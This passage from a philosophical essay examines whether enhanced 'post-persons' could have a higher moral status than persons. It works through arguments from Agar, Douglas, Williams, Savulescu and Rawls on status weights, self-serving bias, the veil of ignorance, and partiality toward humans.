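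Counting losses double is a less clear case. If Ann has 60 units, Ben has 50 and they swap, Ann's loss counts as 20 and Ben's gain as 10, so the swap seems to make things worse by 10, and so does swapping back. Someone who used this rule would be biased towards the status quo but not necessarily towards persons. To find out, we could ask whether she would also count post-persons' losses double if they already existed and persons proposed to take 10 units from each of them. If she counted only persons' losses double, Persson's charge would be fair.

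### Adding persons to a world of animals

Douglas imagines a God-like observer, neither animal nor person, who has to decide whether to add persons to a world of other animals. Her choice closely resembles the one Agar describes. She has no obligation to create persons, and if she did create them, their needs would take precedence over the animals' needs and nothing would compensate the animals.

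Suppose there are 1,000 animals with 10 units of welfare each, and creating persons would reduce this to 8, a total loss of 2,000. Creating 50 persons with 60 units each would add 3,000 units, which would outweigh the loss even if a unit of welfare mattered equally whoever had it. Creating only 20 would add 1,200 units, which would outweigh the loss only if the observer gave persons a status weight more than 1.67 times that of animals. So she might approve of creating persons because their lives would be so good, because their status was higher, or both.

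Douglas concludes only that it isn't clearly wrong for the observer to create persons, but this is enough to challenge Agar. If it were always wrong to impose uncompensated losses on existing beings in order to create beings that nobody had to create, creating persons would clearly be wrong.

The example also leads to an argument from consistency:

1. The good lives of persons could justify creating them, even though animals would lose by it and receive no compensation.
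2. Post-persons would stand to persons roughly as persons stand to animals.
3. So, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases, the good lives of post-persons could justify creating them, even though persons would lose by it.

Impartiality requires us to treat like cases alike when we compare whole outcomes. Anyone who accepts the argument's first premise but rejects its conclusion needs a reason not to extend the argument beyond persons. The argument doesn't show that we should create post-persons.

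One reply is to reject the first premise and say that the observer shouldn't create persons either. This is consistent, and Agar could accept it. He thinks that humans may sacrifice animals now that humans exist, but this doesn't commit him to thinking that the arrival of humans was good. Nor would he have to say that humans should disappear, since existing persons have claims that possible ones don't. But he would have to say that the world should have been left without science, literature or anyone capable of caring about animals' rights. Most readers who fear a loss to persons would probably find this harder to accept than Persson's objection.

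Someone who wants to keep the first premise might argue that personhood is a threshold. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams answers Nozick's question about superior visitors by suggesting that meat-eaters may care about an animal's absolute level of understanding rather than how far it is below ours. Persons can understand a loss, object to it and ask for a justification, and they could still do so if cleverer beings arrived. On this view, we might allow persons' gains to outweigh animals' losses without allowing post-persons' gains to outweigh persons' losses.

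This is a principled reason for stopping at persons, but Agar can't easily use it. If the ability to ask for a justification protects persons from being outweighed, it should also protect them from post-persons who want to use them in experiments. Persons would then keep the immunity that Agar expects them to lose, and we would have much less reason to fear creating post-persons. Agar needs the threshold to be strong enough to rule out creating post-persons but too weak to rule out post-persons sacrificing persons later.

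Another possible difference is the size of the gains. The first persons would bring kinds of value that had never existed, whereas post-persons might only bring more of what persons already have. Persons might also have more to lose than animals, because they would know that others could now permissibly sacrifice them. These are good reasons if they are true. But anyone who relies on them is weighing gains against losses. Agar also believes that persons can't describe what makes post-persons special, so he can hardly be sure that post-persons would bring nothing new.

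A more general worry is that the reasoning could be repeated indefinitely. Suppose new kinds of beings keep coming into existence, and each time everyone below them loses 10 units while the newcomers gain more than the total lost. Persons would drop from 60 units to 50, then to 40, and would have nothing after the sixth arrival, even though the total had risen each time. This seems a good reason to guarantee everyone some minimum before adding up the rest. It isn't a reason to protect persons in particular, because animals could be reduced to nothing in the same way, and so could post-persons once beings above them arrived.

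### Judges with something to gain

It is suspicious that persons find it so natural to think no being could have a higher moral status than theirs. DeGrazia argued in favour of his interests model that, because it gives every sentient being equal status, enhanced beings would not outrank us. Douglas replies that we would prefer not to be outranked because it would be bad for us, and that this preference is no evidence about morality.

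DeGrazia himself warned against accounts of moral status that rely on intuitions distorted by self-interest. Douglas thinks this warning also applies to anyone who adopts the interests model partly because it keeps humans from being outranked. The model might still be correct, and Douglas is sympathetic to it for other reasons.

The same suspicion applies to the belief that persons rank above animals. Lucius Caviola describes how people value dogs above pigs, horses above cows, and their own species far above any other. Mental capacities don't obviously explain why a dog should rank above a pig. People seem more likely to rank them this way because they are fond of dogs and want to eat pigs. If we rank animals partly by what suits us, we should be less confident when we put ourselves at the top.

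This strengthens the doubt about whether humans may experiment on monkeys, and so about Agar's inference that post-persons could experiment on us.

Post-persons would have a motive for bias too, since they would gain from outranking us. Agar believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians gain nothing if they are right. To support deferring to post-persons, Agar uses Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those we would accept if we were ideally rational and fully informed. Post-persons wouldn't meet that ideal, but they would be closer to it than we are.

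Agar requires post-persons to be sincere, but this doesn't remove the worry about bias, because people with a self-serving bias usually believe what they say. Many educated slave owners sincerely thought slavery was justified. Their education may even have made things worse by helping them invent better arguments for it.

Agar could answer that he assumes post-persons will treat persons exactly as they deserve. But even if this is true, we need some way to tell. He points out that beings of lower status might notice that higher beings often make them suffer, but not understand why this is justified. Fair and selfish treatment by post-persons might therefore look much the same to persons.

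We would have more reason to trust post-persons' judgements about moral status if those judgements went against their own interests. If they concluded that they did not outrank us, that would be strong evidence that they were right. If they claimed to outrank us but agreed that still higher beings could sacrifice them, we could at least trust them to be consistent. A post-person who had once been a person would be a better witness than most because she would know both kinds of life, although she would now have an interest in one side. The same test applies to persons. Agar is a person and argues that post-persons would outrank him, so nobody can accuse him of believing it because it suits him.

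However, showing that someone benefits from a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A tenant who says the rent is too high may be right. If both persons and post-persons have an interest in the answer, we have to look at their arguments, or find a procedure that prevents either from favouring itself.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Rawls proposed that we choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if we didn't know our own talents, wealth or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be poor would have no reason to choose rules that favoured the rich. Similarly, we could imagine a chooser who doesn't know whether she will be a person or a post-person.

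Suppose both kinds of being already exist. If the chooser has an equal chance of being the person with 50 units or the post-person with 80, she can expect 65 units. If the person and post-person swap levels, she can still expect 65. She has no reason to give post-persons' welfare extra weight, because a unit will be worth the same to her whichever she is. To get the effect of a status weight of 2, we would have to make her twice as likely to be the post-person. She could then expect 70 units in the first case and 60 in the second, which are the earlier scores of 210 and 180 divided by three.

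With equal chances, the procedure therefore passes the swap test and takes no account of status. Someone who thinks status should count will say the chooser has ignored a relevant difference. We can't use the veil to settle this disagreement, because we have to decide how to set the chances before we use it.

A further problem arises when the choice is whether to create post-persons. In outcome A, 100 persons have 60 units each. In B1 and B2, these persons have 50 units each, and ten post-persons have 80 each in B1 and 120 each in B2. If the chooser knows that she will exist in every outcome, she can expect 60 units in A, about 52.7 in B1 and about 56.4 in B2, so she will choose A. But if she might be any of the 110 possible individuals, she has a 10 in 110 chance of never existing in A. If we count never existing as zero, she can expect only about 54.5 units in A, so she will prefer B2 to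 A and A to B1.

The first method ranks outcomes by average welfare and the second by total welfare. The second also requires treating never existing as a state with a value for the chooser, which Bykvist and Campbell think is a mistake. Rawls thought that people behind the veil should avoid gambling and make the worst position as good as possible. Among those who exist, the worst position is 60 in A and 50 in the other two, so A is best by his rule.

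It isn't clear that a person could imagine being a post-person. She can imagine becoming one, at least if she would survive the enhancement. It is harder for her to imagine never having been human, although Rawls requires only that the chooser not rely on knowing what she is. A more serious difficulty is that, if Agar is right, she couldn't properly understand a higher status without having it. Either she couldn't judge how well post-persons' lives went, or we would be relying on a post-person's judgement.

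A person choosing rules behind the veil of ignorance would have an easier task if she needed only a rough idea of how well post-persons' lives went. We can suppose that we might be dogs and choose rules against cruelty, even though we can't think like dogs and they can't choose rules. Mark Rowlands, for example, has argued that people behind the veil shouldn't know which species they belong to.

Rawls didn't extend the veil this far. In his view, anyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice, and having more of that capacity makes no difference. Persons and post-persons would therefore be equals, and post-persons couldn't claim extra protection because they reason better. This would reassure persons, but only because Rawls already assumes that personhood is a threshold.

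### Loyalty to human beings

Williams would reject the search for a neutral standpoint. *The Human Prejudice* starts from the idea that there is no cosmic point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They are important to us, and Williams thinks this is enough to explain why we give them special consideration. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how well they reason.

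An obvious objection to favouring humans is that racists also favour their own kind. Williams replies that racists, when challenged, usually fall back on something other than race, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. He admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice. But he thinks philosophers who appeal to self-awareness or rationality instead have the same problem, because they can't explain why those properties have cosmic importance either.

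Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They find our attachment to our own species and culture destabilising, so they plan to remove it painlessly. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. He next supposes that the aliens conclude, after careful study, that things will never improve in our part of the universe until we are gone. Someone who had given up every human prejudice might have to agree with them. For Williams, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

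Williams also notes, without trying to explain why, that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. If these people are right, persons might have a better excuse for loyalty when facing post-persons than humans have when dealing with animals. Similarly, a small nation's defence of its language against a powerful neighbour seems different from the neighbour's suppression of that language.

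Julian Savulescu, in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings*, replied that species membership is arbitrary because it depends only on facts about genes or interbreeding. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, describes an example of Savulescu's in which half the people we know turn out to have bodies made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care very much, and Savulescu infers that we don't really value species membership. Grau answers that we would still think of them as human in the everyday sense, which isn't the sense biologists use. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu.

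Grau's answer is convincing about the silicon people, but it makes loyalty to humanity less useful to Agar. If we would accept silicon people as human, we might also accept post-persons who had grown up in our families and still lived among us.

Savulescu thinks that self-interest could justify resisting aliens who want to kill us, even if morality required us to give up our lives. Similarly, a soldier might have most reason to desert even though it was his duty to stay. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified without loyalty to humans. Grau also quotes Singer, who says "I'm on the side that does what is right" and refuses to choose a side by species.

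Savulescu later co-wrote a more limited defence of partiality, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), which compares two rescues from a burning building. If we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, they think we must save the alien. But if the human is also a person, they find it plausible that we may save the human. They suggest this is because humans share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons.

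They think shared history gives us only weak reasons to favor humans, which apply once we have met our stronger duties to persons of any kind. So the human may come first when their claims are equal, but if the alien were a post-person with a stronger claim, we might have to save the alien. Shared history is also a better reason to favor humans over aliens than over post-persons descended from us. An enhanced human has the same ancestors as her unenhanced sister, so someone who values this history has a reason to care about both.

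Agar has a different defence, which doesn't depend on species or history. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), a reply to the philosopher John Danaher, he discusses posthumans, who are radically enhanced but need not have a higher moral status. He says there is nothing "objectively inferior" about being one, but that many of the things we care about most assume human abilities. Jane Austen's novels matter to us because of what we learn from them about human beings, and we love our families in distinctively human ways. Agar thinks these values make it unwise for him to become a posthuman, just as they make it unwise to become a chimpanzee, although there is nothing objectively inferior about chimpanzees either.

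He also thinks that people who don't expect to be enhanced can reject the verdict of a cleverer judge who considers their deepest commitments worthless. This is compatible with his deference to post-persons about moral status, since people may know best what matters in their own lives without being the best judges of whose moral status is higher. He sees nothing wrong with preferring human children to posthuman ones, although he would accept posthuman children if they were the only way to avoid an apocalypse.

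These are good reasons for people to refuse enhancement for themselves. They have less bearing on what others may do, because someone who cares more about mathematics than about Austen might reasonably choose it. They also don't show that a world with posthumans would be worse, and Agar doesn't claim in the letter that they do.

### What partiality would allow

If some partiality towards persons is justified, persons may be allowed to do quite a lot to protect themselves. They could refuse to fund or take part in research that might produce post-persons. Banning enhancement would be harder to justify, because the people who wanted to become post-persons would also be persons, with the same claim to our loyalty.

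If post-persons came to exist, persons might be allowed to resist being sacrificed even if the sacrifice was permissible. Thomas Hobbes thought that a prisoner may resist his executioner even if the sentence is just. But partiality has limits. A mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, but most people think she may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her child. Persons presumably may not kill innocent post-persons just to recover the 10 units they each lost.

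None of this requires the outcome to be bad overall. Pugh and colleagues give the example of someone who can save either his drowning brother or two drowning strangers. He may be permitted to save his brother, but this doesn't make the death of two people better than the death of one. They also describe the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that we can have reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. In their example, we might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to make room for a finer one, while admitting that the new pyramid would be better.

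If one group's partiality could make an outcome bad overall, so could any other group's. Post-persons could presumably be loyal to one another for the same sorts of reasons as persons, such as a shared history or a valued way of life. If persons' loyalty made B2 worse than A overall, post-persons' loyalty would make B2 better than A overall, and B2 can't be both. Each group might be justified in preferring the outcome that was better for it, but a judge who belonged to neither would still have to compare persons' losses with post-persons' gains.
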